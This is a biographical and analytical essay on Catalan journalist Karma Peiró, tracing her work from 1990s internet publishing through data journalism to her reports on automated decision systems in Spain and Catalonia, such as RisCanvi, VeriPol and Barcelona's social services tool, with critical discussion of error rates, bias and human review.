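# Karma Peiró: from early Catalan internet journalism to the ethics of artificial intelligence

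## Reporting on the internet and working online, 1992 to 2012

Karma Peiró (Barcelona, 1968) is a Catalan journalist who has covered information technology since 1995. She first covered the internet, when very few homes in Spain had a connection, and later open data and the algorithms that public bodies use. In 2020 she co-wrote a report on artificial intelligence and automated decisions in Catalonia for the Catalan Data Protection Authority (APDCAT), which supervises how Catalan institutions use personal data. She also sits on the advisory council of the Observatory for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence of Catalonia (OEIAC) and on the ethics committee of the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya, according to *Karma Peiró*, an undated profile from CTG UAlbany, a research centre at the University at Albany in New York State.

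Some terms recur throughout Peiró's career. An algorithm is a set of steps for solving a problem or carrying out a task, which here a computer usually follows. Automated decision-making is the use of algorithms to make decisions about people, or to produce scores that officials use to decide. Open data are data, mostly from public bodies, that anyone may reuse. Data journalism is reporting based on collecting and analysing datasets.

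Institutions probably turn to Peiró, a journalist, for advice on AI because her reporting gradually led her to the subject. A reporter who asks public bodies for their data will eventually ask what their software does with it, and someone then has to explain the answer to people who don't program. Peiró had practice at this, because in the mid-1990s she worked explaining the internet to strangers over the telephone.

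### Servicom, *Web* and en.red.ando

The fullest account of Peiró's early years is *Karma Peiró*, a festival profile from about 2015 by the Centre de Cultura Contemporània de Barcelona (CCCB). She began in 1992 at Spanish Television (TVE), the state broadcaster. In 1995 she came into contact with the new technologies through Servicom, which CCCB calls the first internet provider for private users.

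Olivares-García, Méndez-Majuelos and Román-San-Miguel (2024) questioned eight people who had worked in Spanish media and technology at the time, including Peiró, for *The commercialization of the Internet in Spain and its impact on communication*. According to the paper, Goya Servicios Telemáticos came before Servicom, selling internet access to companies and individuals from 1992. Eudald Domenech founded Servicom in 1994 and aimed it at the general public, whereas Goya had expected its customers to be a minority of businesses. Servicom's subscribers dialled into a private network modelled on CompuServe and America Online, where they found news, weather, lists of pharmacies on duty, forums and chats, and could connect to the wider internet.

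Peiró spent much of her job telling callers what the internet was. Getting them connected was harder. Their modems carried 14,400 bits per second, and at that speed a 100-kilobyte picture takes nearly a minute to arrive. Users paid by the minute on top of a monthly fee, and nobody else in the house could use the phone while they were online. Servicom eventually created a technical department to deal with the connection problems. In 1996 only 1% of Spain's population had internet access at home.

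Servicom reached more than 40,000 subscribers, but it lost its advantage after the telephone company Telefónica launched Infovía in December 1995. This network let customers anywhere in Spain reach any provider through one number, 055, at the price of a local call. Servicom had spent heavily on placing its own modems around the country, but now a small firm could offer national access at very little cost. By 1998 Spain had more than 400 providers, compared with 32 in France. Retevisión bought Servicom that year, after it had belonged to Iberdrola and Grupo Zeta.

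Peiró described this squeeze while it was happening, in a 1996 article on the past, present and future of the internet in Spain. It appeared in the fourth issue of *Web*, a Godó Group magazine she had coordinated since 1995. She had worked at Servicom, so she was not a neutral witness to its troubles, but the growth in the number of providers supports her account. The Godó Group was an established press company whose main newspaper was *La Vanguardia* of Barcelona. The paper began as the organ of a political party and became independent in 1888, according to *La Vanguardia electrónica* (2014), an IE Business School teaching case on its online edition.

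Newspapers had only just started to publish online. *El periodisme es capbussa dins l'era digital*, Casadevall's look back at 1995 for the Catalan journalists' association, describes how *Avui* became the first daily in Spain with a website and *El Periódico de Catalunya* and *La Vanguardia* followed the same year. They mostly copied the printed paper onto the screen. David Domingo, who teaches digital journalism at the Universitat Rovira i Virgili, recalls that the newspapers left the websites to their own technicians and kept journalists out of the work.

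The more original work came from outside the big publishers. In May 1995 Vicent Partal and Assumpció Maresma launched the site that soon became VilaWeb. It began as a directory of web pages in Catalan and then became a news site, where each item was a headline and a few lines. Connecting through Infovía cost 139 pesetas an hour, about 84 euro cents, so the staff built the pages offline and connected only to update them. "We didn't quite know what we were doing," Partal admitted sixteen years later. Online publishers had no agreed way to measure their audience until March 1997, when the body that audits Spanish newspaper circulation adopted rules for it.

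CCCB credits Peiró with coordinating the First International Congress on Electronic Publications, evidently the May 1998 meeting whose conclusions Casadevall draws on. One speaker there, the journalist Mercè Molist, pointed to publications that had started from nothing, without a strong publishing group behind them, such as VilaWeb and en.red.ando. Luis Ángel Fernández Hermana, a founding member of a group of digital journalists, thought the relationship between a publication and its readers was changing. He saw the two as a kind of trading floor for communication, where supply and demand fed each other.

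Fernández Hermana founded en.red.ando, one of the first electronic magazines in Spain, in 1996, and Peiró became its editor-in-chief in 1998. Fernández Hermana wrote an editorial every week, 425 in all, until the magazine closed in July 2004. The editorials dealt with the social, political and economic setting of the growing network. In an interview with Arjona (2012), in *¿Para qué querría la gente algo como Internet?*, he called himself an arts man who had slipped into science and technology, and said that he could not have written about the technology alone even if he had wanted to. In 1999 the company also started en.medi@, which he describes as the first modern social network on the internet. Others would dispute that, but the project shows how early the magazine's staff were trying to organise their readers as well as write for them.

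It is hard to judge how much of this outlook was Peiró's own, but her recollections to Olivares-García and colleagues, more than two decades later, offer some evidence. She remembered thousands of websites turning black in protest at the US Telecommunications Act of 1996, which she saw as an attempt by President Bill Clinton to control what people published online. She also recalled the plan for an "Internet 2" that would link universities, research centres and private companies, the threat of a first-class and a second-class internet, and how email had helped bring more than fifty thousand people to Seattle in 1999 to protest against the World Trade Organization. She was less sure about the business side, and when providers began to multiply she couldn't see how they would make money. Later events may have sharpened these memories, but most are about who controls the network and who gets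 left out of it, and both concerns are plain in what she wrote in 2005.

### The Tunis summit

According to the CCCB, Peiró taught at the Open University of Catalonia, the International University of Catalonia and the University of Vic between 2003 and 2007. In 2004 and 2005 she also directed and presented *Bits de Nit* on the public station Catalunya Ràdio.

In November 2005 the United Nations held the second phase of its World Summit on the Information Society in Tunis. In a Catalan opinion piece, *Societat de la Informació?* ("Information Society?"), Peiró complained that hardly anyone had noticed the summit. She had found little about it in the press or on radio and television, and the coverage she did find was much the same everywhere, with very little criticism. This made her wonder whether the "information society" really existed or was just a pretty headline.

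By her figures, the summit drew more than 19,000 participants from 174 countries and accredited 1,200 journalists. Delegates were to discuss how to close the "digital divide" between people with and without access to information technology, and whether control of internet domain names should remain solely American.

She thought the choice of host country made the lack of criticism worse. Tunisia had almost no free information. The Interior Ministry directly controlled the press and broadcasting, and President Ben Ali controlled all other communication. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders used the summit to present a list of fifteen countries hostile to the internet, including Tunisia. There were complaints that journalists from the French daily *Libération* had been harassed. Civil society groups had planned a parallel Citizens' Summit, but it never took place because the authorities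 refused entry to human rights defenders and censored documents and speeches.

Nicholas Negroponte presented a green 100-dollar laptop, made at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and equipped with Wi-Fi and free software, as one answer to the digital divide. Peiró passed on doubts she had read on Mística, a mailing list, about whether it is right to give a networked machine to people whose vital needs are different, and about what the companies that make it want. She did not answer either question. She also noted that a Latin American news agency had welcomed the use of free software as an alternative to proprietary software.

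All this led to her main claim, that the internet had once again supplied what traditional media failed to cover "for lack of space, time or knowledge". It seemed to her that the true information society existed only online, because the criticism, analysis and debate were there. Anyone could now report from anywhere without large resources, and she asked whether the traditional media were rethinking their role in response.

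Her own examples support only part of this. She counted Clark Boyd's podcasts, which included interviews with Tunisian dissidents, among the best of the online coverage, but Boyd was a reporter for the BBC, so only the publishing had moved online in his case. The *Libération* journalists also worked for an old newspaper, and their harassment suggests that the authorities did not consider them harmless. Another of her examples, videos of ministers' speeches, is official material rather than criticism. She based her judgement of the press on what she happened to come across and did not count articles or broadcasts.

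The list of hostile countries is a bigger problem for the argument than she seems to have noticed. If Tunisia was an enemy of the internet, then people in the host country, unlike readers in Barcelona, could not simply go online for the debate that their newspapers left out.

These objections least weaken the example of the mailing list. There, people without a newspaper's backing argued openly about whether poor countries should want the laptop at all, a debate the press she read did not offer. It would have been easier to defend the narrower claim that, for a reader with a connection and the patience to search, the internet added voices and detail that the daily news left out.

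### Looking after the readers

Peiró became community manager at *La Vanguardia* in 2007. She held the same role from 2008 to 2012 at 324.cat, the news portal of the public broadcasters TV3 and Catalunya Ràdio.

Newsroom community managers in that period handled the comments, forum posts, blogs, photographs and videos that readers sent in. They set the rules, removed what broke them and decided where the rest should appear. According to *La participació dels usuaris als diaris digitals de Catalunya* (Díaz Noci, Domingo Santamaría and colleagues, 2009), a report for the Catalan press council, *La Vanguardia* was the first of the seven newspapers studied to open its news to comments, in 2006, and it set up a team to manage them. It received 800 comments a day that year and 8,000 a day in 2009, by which time the team had four full-time members. Peiró's year there came early in this period of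 growth.

The newspaper had chosen the most open system. Readers did not have to register, and moderators checked comments only after they had appeared. During the study, one story about the arrest of a mayor in a corruption case drew 871 comments between 11:20 in the morning and eight in the evening, about one every 36 seconds. Banned-word filters were of limited use because readers found endless ways to disparage someone without using those words. Díaz Noci and colleagues concluded that neither the staff nor the software could moderate the comments adequately. They would have preferred checks before publication, but admitted that publishers would object to the cost. Enric Sierra, who ran the newspaper's digital newsroom, was much more positive. He thought most comments were valid and that misuse by a minority was no reason to stop accepting them.

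For *Models de participació de les audiències en mitjans digitals catalans*, Suau and Masip (2011) interviewed the people responsible for four Catalan news sites in May and June 2010. Peiró spoke for the public portal, then called 3cat24, which required participants to register. She accepted that this meant fewer comments and said that high numbers were not the aim. Registration deterred uncivil users and gave the portal basic data on each participant, which she considered a benefit. She acknowledged that the portal could be selective because its link to the public broadcaster guaranteed a steady flow of visitors. Commercial newspapers had no such guarantee, but *El Periódico* also restricted comments to registered users after problem comments had overwhelmed its staff.

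The portal was keen to publish readers' videos and photographs, but kept them clearly separate from its journalists' work. Peiró defended this by arguing that the broadcaster was a public body and that its news programmes had a reputation for quality to protect. In 2005 she had celebrated the fact that anyone could now be a reporter. Her later position was more cautious, and reflects the experience of having to decide what a broadcaster publishes under its name. The two positions are compatible, because people can publish what they like while a public broadcaster need only vouch for what its own newsroom has checked.

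The news sites did not quite have the kind of debate she admired on the Mística list, either. Suau and Masip found that readers answered one another or got no answer, and that the outlets never joined in.

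## Data journalism and a first survey of automated decisions, 2013 to 2019

Peiró's job at 324.cat ended in 2012, and her next projects dealt with data. In May 2013 she and the investigative journalist Mar Cabra organised the First Data Journalism and Open Data Conference at the CCCB. Cabra had managed data research at the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists since 2011 and had worked there on a leak of 2.5 million documents about tax havens. The documents contained 130,000 names, and 86 journalists in 46 countries took a year and a half to work through them.

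By about 2015 Peiró was coordinating monthly data journalism sessions at the centre, with workshops and presentations of local projects, according to CCCB's festival profile. She also belonged to the Spanish group of the Open Knowledge Foundation, which campaigns for open data. The group held a second conference in Barcelona and Madrid in April 2014, which included a weekend of practical training in data visualisation and coding. CCCB's *II Data Journalism and Open Data Conference* lists a talk on *Quién Manda* ("Who's in Charge"), a map of power in Spain made by Civio, a non-profit newsroom in Madrid.

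Peiró also wrote an introduction to the field with Javier Guallar, a university lecturer in documentation. *Introducció al periodisme de dades* proposed a definition and a classification of data journalism, and compared it with related practices such as infographics and precision journalism.

She held several other posts in these years, but their dates are unclear from the profiles. Around 2015 she coordinated technology communities for Barcelona City Council's creativity and innovation department and taught digital journalism at Blanquerna, the communication school of Ramon Llull University. She also made a podcast, *Ladridos al amo*, with Fernández Hermana, her former colleague at en.red.ando. Barcelona Metròpolis, the city's magazine, still listed the council post in October 2022, but in almost the same words as the older profile, so this is weak evidence that she still held it. At some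 point she was executive editor of Nació Digital, a Catalan-language news site, a job that a 2022 profile mentions in the past tense without dates.

By 2019 she was co-directing a diploma in data journalism at Blanquerna. She also sat on the city's advisory council on transparency, the board of the Barcelona Open Data Initiative and the Council for the Governance of Information and Archives.

### "The Cambrian Age of Journalism"

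Peiró explained why she thought all this mattered in *The Cambrian Age of Journalism*, an essay the CCCB published shortly before the 2014 conference. The title comes from Nicola Hughes, a journalist at *The Times* of London who had left CNN in 2011 to learn programming. In the Cambrian period, more than 500 million years ago, many new kinds of animal appeared in a geologically short time. Hughes thought journalism was going through something similar, as people experimented with statistics, code and new ways of telling stories. She expected competition to follow, and then extinctions.

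Peiró was more interested in what data could do for citizens. She wrote that numbers now describe almost everything, from world poverty to a person's daily steps, and that the best response is to learn to analyse them. She quoted the philosopher Pierre Lévy, who had observed that big governments, laboratories and corporations were the ones exploiting the mass of data on the internet. Peiró saw the challenge as democratising that work, so that citizens could understand the data and use them for their own interests. Gabriela Rodríguez, a programmer and activist she interviewed, thought that once citizens could read code and data, they would be able to make their own decisions and hold governments to account.

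Peiró's examples mostly involve professionals, though. Hughes changed career to learn to code, Rodríguez was on a fellowship that placed programmers in newsrooms, and the tax haven investigation needed dozens of reporters. These examples show that journalists can do much more once they learn to program or work with someone who can, but not that most citizens will ever analyse a dataset. Citizens could still benefit if someone independent of governments and companies analysed the data and published the working, and I suspect the examples don't support any broader claim of democratisation.

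Peiró's opening example was Nate Silver, a statistician who gave Barack Obama a 90.9% chance of winning the 2012 US presidential election and called all 50 states correctly. She wrote that *The New York Times* hired him after this success, but he had been publishing there since 2010. She also didn't mention that his forecasts relied mainly on opinion polls that other people had paid for and carried out.

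The essay describes algorithms as a tool that a clever outsider can use to beat the experts. Five years later, Peiró was writing about algorithms that officials used on prisoners, the unemployed and people who reported a robbery.

### The Spain chapter of *Automating Society*

In 2019, AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation in Berlin, published *Automating Society*, a survey of automated decision-making (ADM) in Europe. Peiró wrote its chapter *Spain*, collecting examples from public material such as government plans, research results and company websites. Thirteen of the entries describe particular systems or experiments, from weed mapping for farmers to fraud detection at a bank. She did not test any of them, so most of the performance figures come from people who built, sold or used them. She often signalled this with phrases such as "according to the company".

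She concluded that Spain was still far from regulating ADM. The national government was preparing a digital strategy, and its programmes to promote new technology had small budgets. One offered €4 million to help about 400 industrial companies, or about €10,000 each. The Catalan government had announced a framework of digital rights and duties in July 2018, but it was still a draft.

This was a little too sweeping. As Calatayud (2020) pointed out in *Spain*, the chapter for the next edition, Spanish law did regulate "automated administrative actions". Before using one, a public body was supposed to name the authority responsible for defining how it worked and, if necessary, for auditing its source code. In practice, public bodies released very little about their systems and were reluctant to answer requests. Peiró was right that people had little protection, but this was partly because outsiders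 could not check whether public bodies followed the existing rules.

She also warned that all uses of ADM were at a very experimental stage. Many of her examples were announcements of what AI might do, and it was too early to know whether it would. In one medical example, researchers detected bipolar disorder from brain images with 65% accuracy, which they considered too low for practical use. A Barcelona hospital was still introducing software to diagnose diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Mediktor, an automated diagnosis tool, had a 91.3% success rate measured against medical professionals, but that came from one test on 1,500 patients.

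The word "experimental" does not fit some of the systems with the most power over people. Catalan prisons had used RisCanvi since 2010. The chapter also leaves out VioGén, which police had used since 2007 to estimate the risk that a violent partner or ex-partner will attack again. Calatayud thought VioGén had probably received more public scrutiny than any other ADM system in Spain. These systems had been running long enough to produce results, so a lack of time cannot explain why outsiders knew so little about them.

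The entry on the Spanish Public Employment Service shows how little a survey of public sources could establish. The service's software calculated people's unemployment benefits and allocated job offers, interviews and training places. Over eight years, the number of people receiving benefits for long-term unemployment had fallen by more than half. Peiró wrote that the software's contribution to this was unclear, although the phrase "reduces benefits" in the entry's heading makes the software sound responsible. People may also have found work or used up their entitlement. She also warned that the service ran incompatible programs side by side, so a mistake in a single field could substantially change a payment.

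### Risk scores for prisoners and young offenders

The RisCanvi system estimates the risk that an inmate will be violent or reoffend. Peiró noted that the Catalan government applied it to all inmates, including those who had not committed violent crimes, and had published a very positive evaluation of its predictions. Researchers including Lucía Martínez Garay urged caution. Peiró added that professionals made the actual decisions and approved any measures.

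A signature does not show that anyone reconsidered the algorithm's score. Calatayud cites a 2014 study of VioGén in which police officers left the algorithm's risk level unchanged in 95% of cases. The algorithm may have been right most of the time, and prison staff may behave differently from police officers. *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, a 2026 legal article, deals with automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's suggestion, in both systems.

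RisCanvi was still in use in February 2025, and the Catalan justice department planned to recalibrate it that year, according to the Catalan newspaper *Ara* (2025). *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit by the data company Dribia, had found its predictive power comparable to that of foreign tools and no serious bias by sex, age or nationality in the full version. However, that version had rated as high risk only 18.7% of the inmates who went on to reoffend. The software also had no documentation, so any change depended on one outside consultant.

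The entry on SAVRY, the Structured Assessment of Violence in Youth, describes research comparing experts' assessments with machine learning models. Experts use SAVRY to judge the risk of violence in offenders aged 12 to 18, and it can influence treatment plans and release. Researchers on a project called HUMAINT had records of 4,752 teenagers who committed offences between 2002 and 2010, with SAVRY scores for 855 of them. The models find patterns in data from past cases, including demographic data and criminal history.

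Carlos Castillo, a member of the project, told Peiró that SAVRY was generally fair, while the models tended to discriminate against male defendants, foreigners and people of certain nationalities. Peiró's summary is confusing, because she wrote that humans were "much better than ADM" but that ADM could be more precise. She probably meant that the models predicted reoffending more accurately and the experts treated groups more fairly. If so, choosing between them means deciding how much unfairness to accept for better predictions, and the chapter would have been more useful if it had said this.

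### VeriPol and its error rates

In 2018, Spain's National Police introduced VeriPol, a tool to detect false robbery complaints. Peiró reported the police's figure of 91% accuracy, with 7.3% false negatives and 9.7% false positives. VeriPol analysed written reports, although she wrote that it analysed calls.

Its developers, Quijano-Sánchez, Liberatore and colleagues (2018), in *Applying automatic text-based detection of deceptive language to police reports*, built it from 1,122 robbery reports filed in 2015, of which 588 were false and 534 true. The program counts words and grammatical features in each report and keeps the ones that best separate the two groups. It gives each of these a positive or negative weight and combines them into a probability that the report is false. "Lawyer" and "insurance" raise the probability, while "bus" and "beard" lower it. "Helmet" and "behind" also raise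 it, because false reports often described attackers whom the victim could not see, but they do so even when the report is true.

The study confirms what Peiró's percentages mean. VeriPol missed 43 of the 588 false reports (7.3%) and wrongly flagged 52 of the 534 true ones (9.7%). It did better than two police experts, who were right about 76% and 73% of the time on a sample of the same reports. But an experienced officer had labelled the reports and discarded many uncertain ones, so the test was probably easier than everyday police work.

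An officer looking at a flagged complaint needs to know how likely it is that this person is lying, which depends on how common false complaints are. To take a made-up example that is in neither the study nor Peiró's chapter, suppose that 100 of 1,000 complaints are false. At these error rates, VeriPol would flag about 93 of the false complaints and 87 of the 900 genuine ones, so nearly half of the flagged complaints would be genuine.

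Nobody knows the real share of false complaints. Police proved 3.98% of Spain's robbery reports false in 2015, but more than 80% of cases remained open. In the department most successful at exposing false reports, the share was 57.68%. At the lower rate, VeriPol would flag about 37 false complaints and 93 genuine ones in every thousand reports. At the higher rate, it would flag about 535 false complaints and 41 genuine ones. Its 91% accuracy is therefore not enough to determine whether the software could be quite useful or mostly a nuisance to honest people.

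The best evidence for VeriPol is a pilot in Murcia and Málaga in June 2017. Officers questioned people whose reports VeriPol had given a high probability of being false, and 83.54% of them confessed. This is far better than the made-up example would suggest, perhaps because the officers concentrated on the highest scores. I would not put too much weight on this result, because the officers knew the program's results before they questioned anyone, and the study gives both 64 and 80 as the number of cases closed.

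Two years after the launch, it was still unclear whether the tool worked as intended, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Spanish police plan to extend use of its lie-detector*. Civio's *Spanish National Police stop using Veripol* (2025) reported that the police stopped using it in October 2024, and that the Interior Ministry explained that it was not valid in judicial proceedings. A month earlier, University of Valencia researchers had published a critical report, *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, coordinated by Martínez Garay, whose caution about RisCanvi Peiró had cited in 2019. They objected, among other things, that police officers write the complaints, so the program was assessing an officer's wording rather than the complainant's.

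Civio had asked the ministry for VeriPol's technical specifications in February 2023. Spain's transparency council ruled in Civio's favour that October, but Civio received only links to press releases about the tool's launch and a prize it had won. This is a problem for the hope in Peiró's 2014 essay, because Civio's staff could read code and data but the ministry gave them none.

### The DonaTIC award

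Peiró also worked with the computer scientist Ricardo Baeza-Yates, and the CCCB's digital archive lists an item under both their names. In October 2019 she won a DonaTIC award in the category for people who explain technology to the public. The awards aim to bring more women into technology and recognise those already working in it, according to Punt TIC, a Catalan government website. FIB's *Rosa Maria Badia, Dona TIC Award 2019* (2019) reports eleven awards that year, eight for individual women and three for social and business initiatives.

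## The 2020 report on automated decisions in Catalonia

On 5 February 2020, the Catalan Data Protection Authority (APDCAT) presented a report on artificial intelligence at the Palau Robert in Barcelona. The Catalan Data Protection Authority (2020) had announced that its director, M. Àngels Barbarà, would open the event, Peiró would present the research on automated decisions, and Jordi Soria, its coordinator of technology and information security, would talk about data protection. Peiró wrote the second chapter of the report, *Intel·ligència artificial* (Autoritat Catalana de Protecció de Dades, 2020), which runs to about a hundred pages. APDCAT contributed the legal analysis and the recommendations.

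Peiró had worked from public documents for AlgorithmWatch, but for this report she interviewed about thirty researchers, entrepreneurs and other professionals. They helped her describe more than fifty examples of automated decision systems, from hospitals and prisons to banks and pig farms. She wanted to explain the subject simply, without the alarm of headlines that lack context, and she acknowledged that her selection was far from complete. According to the Catalan Data Protection Authority's press release, she covered both the great benefits of these systems and the danger of discrimination.

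Peiró's interviews gave her plenty of detail, but many of the people she quotes had built the systems they describe. The weakest passage is about child custody cases, where she writes that the Catalan justice system used facial recognition to tell whether someone was lying. Meritxell Bassolas, of the Computer Vision Centre near Barcelona, told her that the system detects lies from tiny facial expressions. When Peiró asked whether it could fail, Bassolas shook her head and said that people had been using and refining the technique for about ten years. The chapter gives no error rate or study to support this, although Peiró had printed VeriPol's error rates a year earlier.

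### How a program learns to discriminate

The chapter begins with how these programs learn. Jordi Vitrià, a computer scientist at the University of Barcelona, gives the example of a bank that refused loans to women for thirty years. A program that learns from the bank's records will go on refusing them, even if nobody writes a rule against women. Ricardo Baeza-Yates adds that the way people collect data can also skew it. If police patrol some districts more than others, they will record more crime in those districts.

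Peiró concludes that algorithms are neither good nor bad, but not neutral either. Elisabet Golobardes, a professor of artificial intelligence at Ramon Llull University, told her that the algorithm is neutral, like a screw in a car, and that the problem lies in the data and the purpose. Peiró quotes a similar remark by Golobardes with approval and doesn't mention the disagreement. Both can be right if Golobardes means the learning method before it has received any data and Peiró means the finished program, which is the only one of the two that a loan applicant deals with.

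Another cause, according to APDCAT's part of the report, is that designers often have the majority in mind, so a program can be accurate for most people but inaccurate for a minority. If the minority is small, errors affecting it barely change the overall accuracy and may go unnoticed.

Peiró's main historical case is St George's, a London medical school that received about 2,500 applications a year in the 1980s. Its vice-dean, Geoffrey Franglen, wrote a program to screen them, based on how staff had judged earlier applicants. At first, both the program and human assessors screened each applicant. Their results agreed 90 to 95% of the time, which Franglen took as proof that the program could replace the human assessors in screening. According to Peiró, the program excluded about 60 applicants a year because they were women or had non-European surnames. That number is better read as an upper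 estimate of how many lost the chance of an interview.

Peiró writes that the school's management noticed the lack of diversity four years later, but the discovery seems to have happened differently. Joe Collier was one of two lecturers at the school who reported the program to the authorities. In *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, Collier (2020) recalls that colleagues accused him of bringing the school into disrepute and warned him that he had lost any chance of a professorship. According to Times Higher Education's *Figure it out*, Black and Asian students also appeared to be well represented at St George's. This makes the case more worrying than Peiró's version, because looking around a lecture hall would not have revealed the problem.

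Her more recent case is a recruitment tool that Amazon launched in 2014, which gave candidates one to five stars. By her account, the tool had learned from CVs collected over ten years when most programmers were men, and it marked down any CV containing the word "woman" or a synonym. A year later, the company realised that it had hired no women for technical jobs such as software developer. Her account is a little muddled, since she introduces the tool as one for recruiting warehouse workers. St George's program in London had copied prejudiced decisions, but Amazon's seems to have become biased only because most of the CVs came from men, which could have happened even at a company that had always judged women fairly.

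### Black boxes and counterfactual explanations

A person who suspects discrimination will want to know how the program reached its result, but often nobody can explain it. Deep learning passes data through many layers of artificial neurons, which adjust during training, and even the designers may be unable to tell which details of a case determined the outcome. Researchers call such a system a black box. Peiró puts software for translation, medical diagnosis and fraud detection in this category, and says that people who ask for an explanation will not get one for now.

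Karina Gibert, a researcher at the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya, tells Peiró that only one branch of artificial intelligence produces decisions that are hard to explain. Programs that follow explicit steps of reasoning are fully explainable, but they need so much computing power that they fail on complex problems. APDCAT likewise says that decisions from rule-based systems are easy to explain, while those from deep learning can be very hard to explain.

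APDCAT describes two ways of making programs more explainable. Researchers can build a second model to explain the first, but its explanation of a particular case may be wrong. Or they can choose a simpler program, which will be less accurate. This trade-off hardly matters for film recommendations, which nobody needs explained, but it is a dilemma in medicine, where both accuracy and explanations matter.

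Sandra Wachter, a researcher at Oxford, thinks people should have a legal right to know why an algorithm made a decision about them, but expects companies and governments to resist publishing their formulas, citing intellectual property or public security. As a partial solution, she proposes counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have had to be different for the result to change. Someone refused a mortgage could ask, "If I earned 10,000 euros more a year, would I have got it?" A rejected job applicant could ask the same about having a master's degree.

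Peiró doesn't discuss how far this answers her own complaint. To answer the mortgage question, the bank only has to run the application again with a higher income, without understanding what happens inside the program. Whether it answers questions of this kind therefore depends mainly on whether it has to, and the technology is a much weaker excuse for refusing.

An applicant can learn from a counterfactual what would change the result, but not whether the rule is fair. When several counterfactuals are true, a bank could also give only the least embarrassing one. It might tell an applicant that a higher salary would have helped, but not that a different address would have helped too.

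Ramon López de Mántaras, a researcher at Spain's national research council, suggests removing race from the data and seeing whether the decision changes. If it does, the program is biased. APDCAT warns that removing such information doesn't guarantee fairness, because people of one nationality may be concentrated in certain parts of a city. A program that uses their addresses can disadvantage them even if it has no data on their nationality.

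The report is inconsistent about what the law requires. Josep Domingo, a computer scientist at the Universitat Rovira i Virgili, told Peiró that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, establishes a right to an explanation. APDCAT is more cautious, noting that the regulation's recitals, which help lawyers interpret it, mention such a right, but its binding articles require only relevant information about the logic of the system. A bank could presumably comply by describing its scoring in general terms, without saying why it turned down a particular customer. APDCAT's reading deserves more weight on a legal point like this.

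### Barcelona's social services

The most detailed public-sector case comes from Barcelona City Council. Its 40 social service centres employed more than 700 professionals and could receive about 50,000 first visits a year. After each interview, the social worker recorded the person's request, the problem and the help the centre had offered. The council fed 300,000 of these interviews into a machine learning system, which suggested what help to offer. By January 2020, three centres had used it.

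Lluís Torrens, the council's director of social innovation, told Peiró that the system's recommendations were more accurate than the professionals' because they varied less. With 700 workers, he said, similar cases can easily get different help, depending on where each worker studied or which problems they know best. The program, which he liked to call "collective intelligence", evens out these differences and leaves the decision to the professional.

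Consistency benefits people whose help would otherwise depend on which social worker they saw, but consistent decisions can still be wrong. Torrens also said that the council had never evaluated its social aid, so it didn't know whether the help had worked. Families who stopped coming might have recovered, given up or left the city. The program had learned what social workers usually offer, and nobody yet knew whether that was what people needed. If most of the staff shared a bad habit, the program would pass it on to the rest.

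Torrens thought it very likely that the results were skewed by origin, sex or age, and the council had commissioned an outside company to check. The council had also followed 950 families for two years in a project called B-MINCOME, which gave them an income and help to get back into work or society. Evaluating the project could eventually show which help works, but the chapter includes no results.

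Torrens also had the more ambitious idea of detecting possible violence in homes where a social worker had missed it. The council would link its records with those of other services, and social workers could coordinate with the police. The idea was still exploratory, but it resembles Aura, an American pilot project meant to predict child abuse at home, which had alarmed Peiró earlier in the chapter. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil had told her about Aura and asked whether she could decide that a child was about to suffer such abuse. When Peiró asked how a machine could know, O'Neil replied that it can't.

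Peiró reassures her readers that Catalonia had not reached such extremes. When Torrens describes his early-warning plan some thirty pages later, she doesn't bring up O'Neil's objection. A warning that leads to a social worker's visit is much milder than one that leads to a child's removal, but it would have been useful to ask how many false alarms the council would accept.

### Who has the last word

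Peiró distinguishes between automated decisions, where the program's result takes effect, and decision support, where a professional considers it first. She says that in health, justice and some teaching, the doctor, judge or teacher always has the last word. But she writes that when many people in the same circumstances apply for social aid, "the automated system decides".

None of her Catalan examples shows this happening. In Barcelona, the social worker made the decision. Gavà, a nearby town, was only starting work on a virtual assistant to tell residents what aid was available and how to apply. The closest case is the Catalan Employment Service's evaluation of grants for training courses, worth up to 50 million euros, for which 300 or 400 organisations competed. Staff used to spend months entering the details of every application by hand, but since 2014 a program with fixed rules had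 done the job in hours. These applicants were organisations, however, and the service said it would never let a program decide whether an individual gets training, because this could lead to discrimination.

The assurance about doctors and teachers has problems too. In one experiment, secondary school pupils marked each other's work, and the teacher marked only a few pupils' work. A program compared each pupil's marking with the teacher's, estimated how reliable it was, and produced a mark for everyone. In an English class, the marks were within 10% of what the teacher would have given. Most pupils therefore got a mark that no teacher had decided, though the method may be a good use of a teacher's time.

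A more serious example is a medical model that the University of Barcelona built to detect whether injured workers were exaggerating their pain, using years of tests and diagnoses. It was used first in Barcelona and then in Seville. Peiró writes that Social Security refuses sick leave when exaggeration is discovered, but she does not say what a doctor does before the refusal. APDCAT includes this system among those where a doctor's involvement is essential.

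Even where a person makes the decision, the review may not achieve much. Antonio Andrés Pueyo, whose research group developed RisCanvi, explained that a prison treatment board validates every risk level and can keep, raise or lower it. The board must justify a change with evidence, but he mentioned no such duty when it keeps the program's result. Agreeing is therefore easier, and the chapter gives no figure for how often the board disagrees. Police officers using VioGén had rarely changed the risk level it assigned.

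There is a good reason to make changes difficult. APDCAT says that professionals' unstructured risk assessments were very inaccurate and depended heavily on the assessor, and even on the assessor's mood. If staff could ignore the score whenever they liked, much of this inconsistency would return. It might be fairer to ask staff for a short reason whether they accept the score or change it, although tired staff could soon turn that into a formality too.

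At St George's in London, people and the program assessed the same applicants and nearly always agreed, because the program had learned from decisions like theirs. Human review therefore could not expose a prejudice that the reviewers shared. A reviewer who looks at one file at a time is also badly placed to notice that a program treats a whole group worse, because that requires comparing results across many cases.

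Human review is more useful for finding what a file leaves out. APDCAT notes that people can explain to a human reviewer why something in their profile matters, or point out what it is missing. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they significantly affect someone, and APDCAT reads this as a prohibition that applies even if nobody objects. Where the score has a serious effect, people also have the right to give their point of view and contest the decision. Such a hearing gives the reviewer new information, so it is likely to be far more useful than having an official sign off on the score.

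López de Mántaras argues that doctors and algorithms make fewer mistakes together because they detect different things. He cites dramatic error rates for breast cancer detection, but the chapter names no study for them, so they are weak evidence. Ricard Gavaldà, who works on hospital data at the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya, proposes the better test of whether the doctor does better with the machine than without it. The same test would suit prison boards and social workers, but Peiró reports no such comparison for them.

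### Trust and inspection

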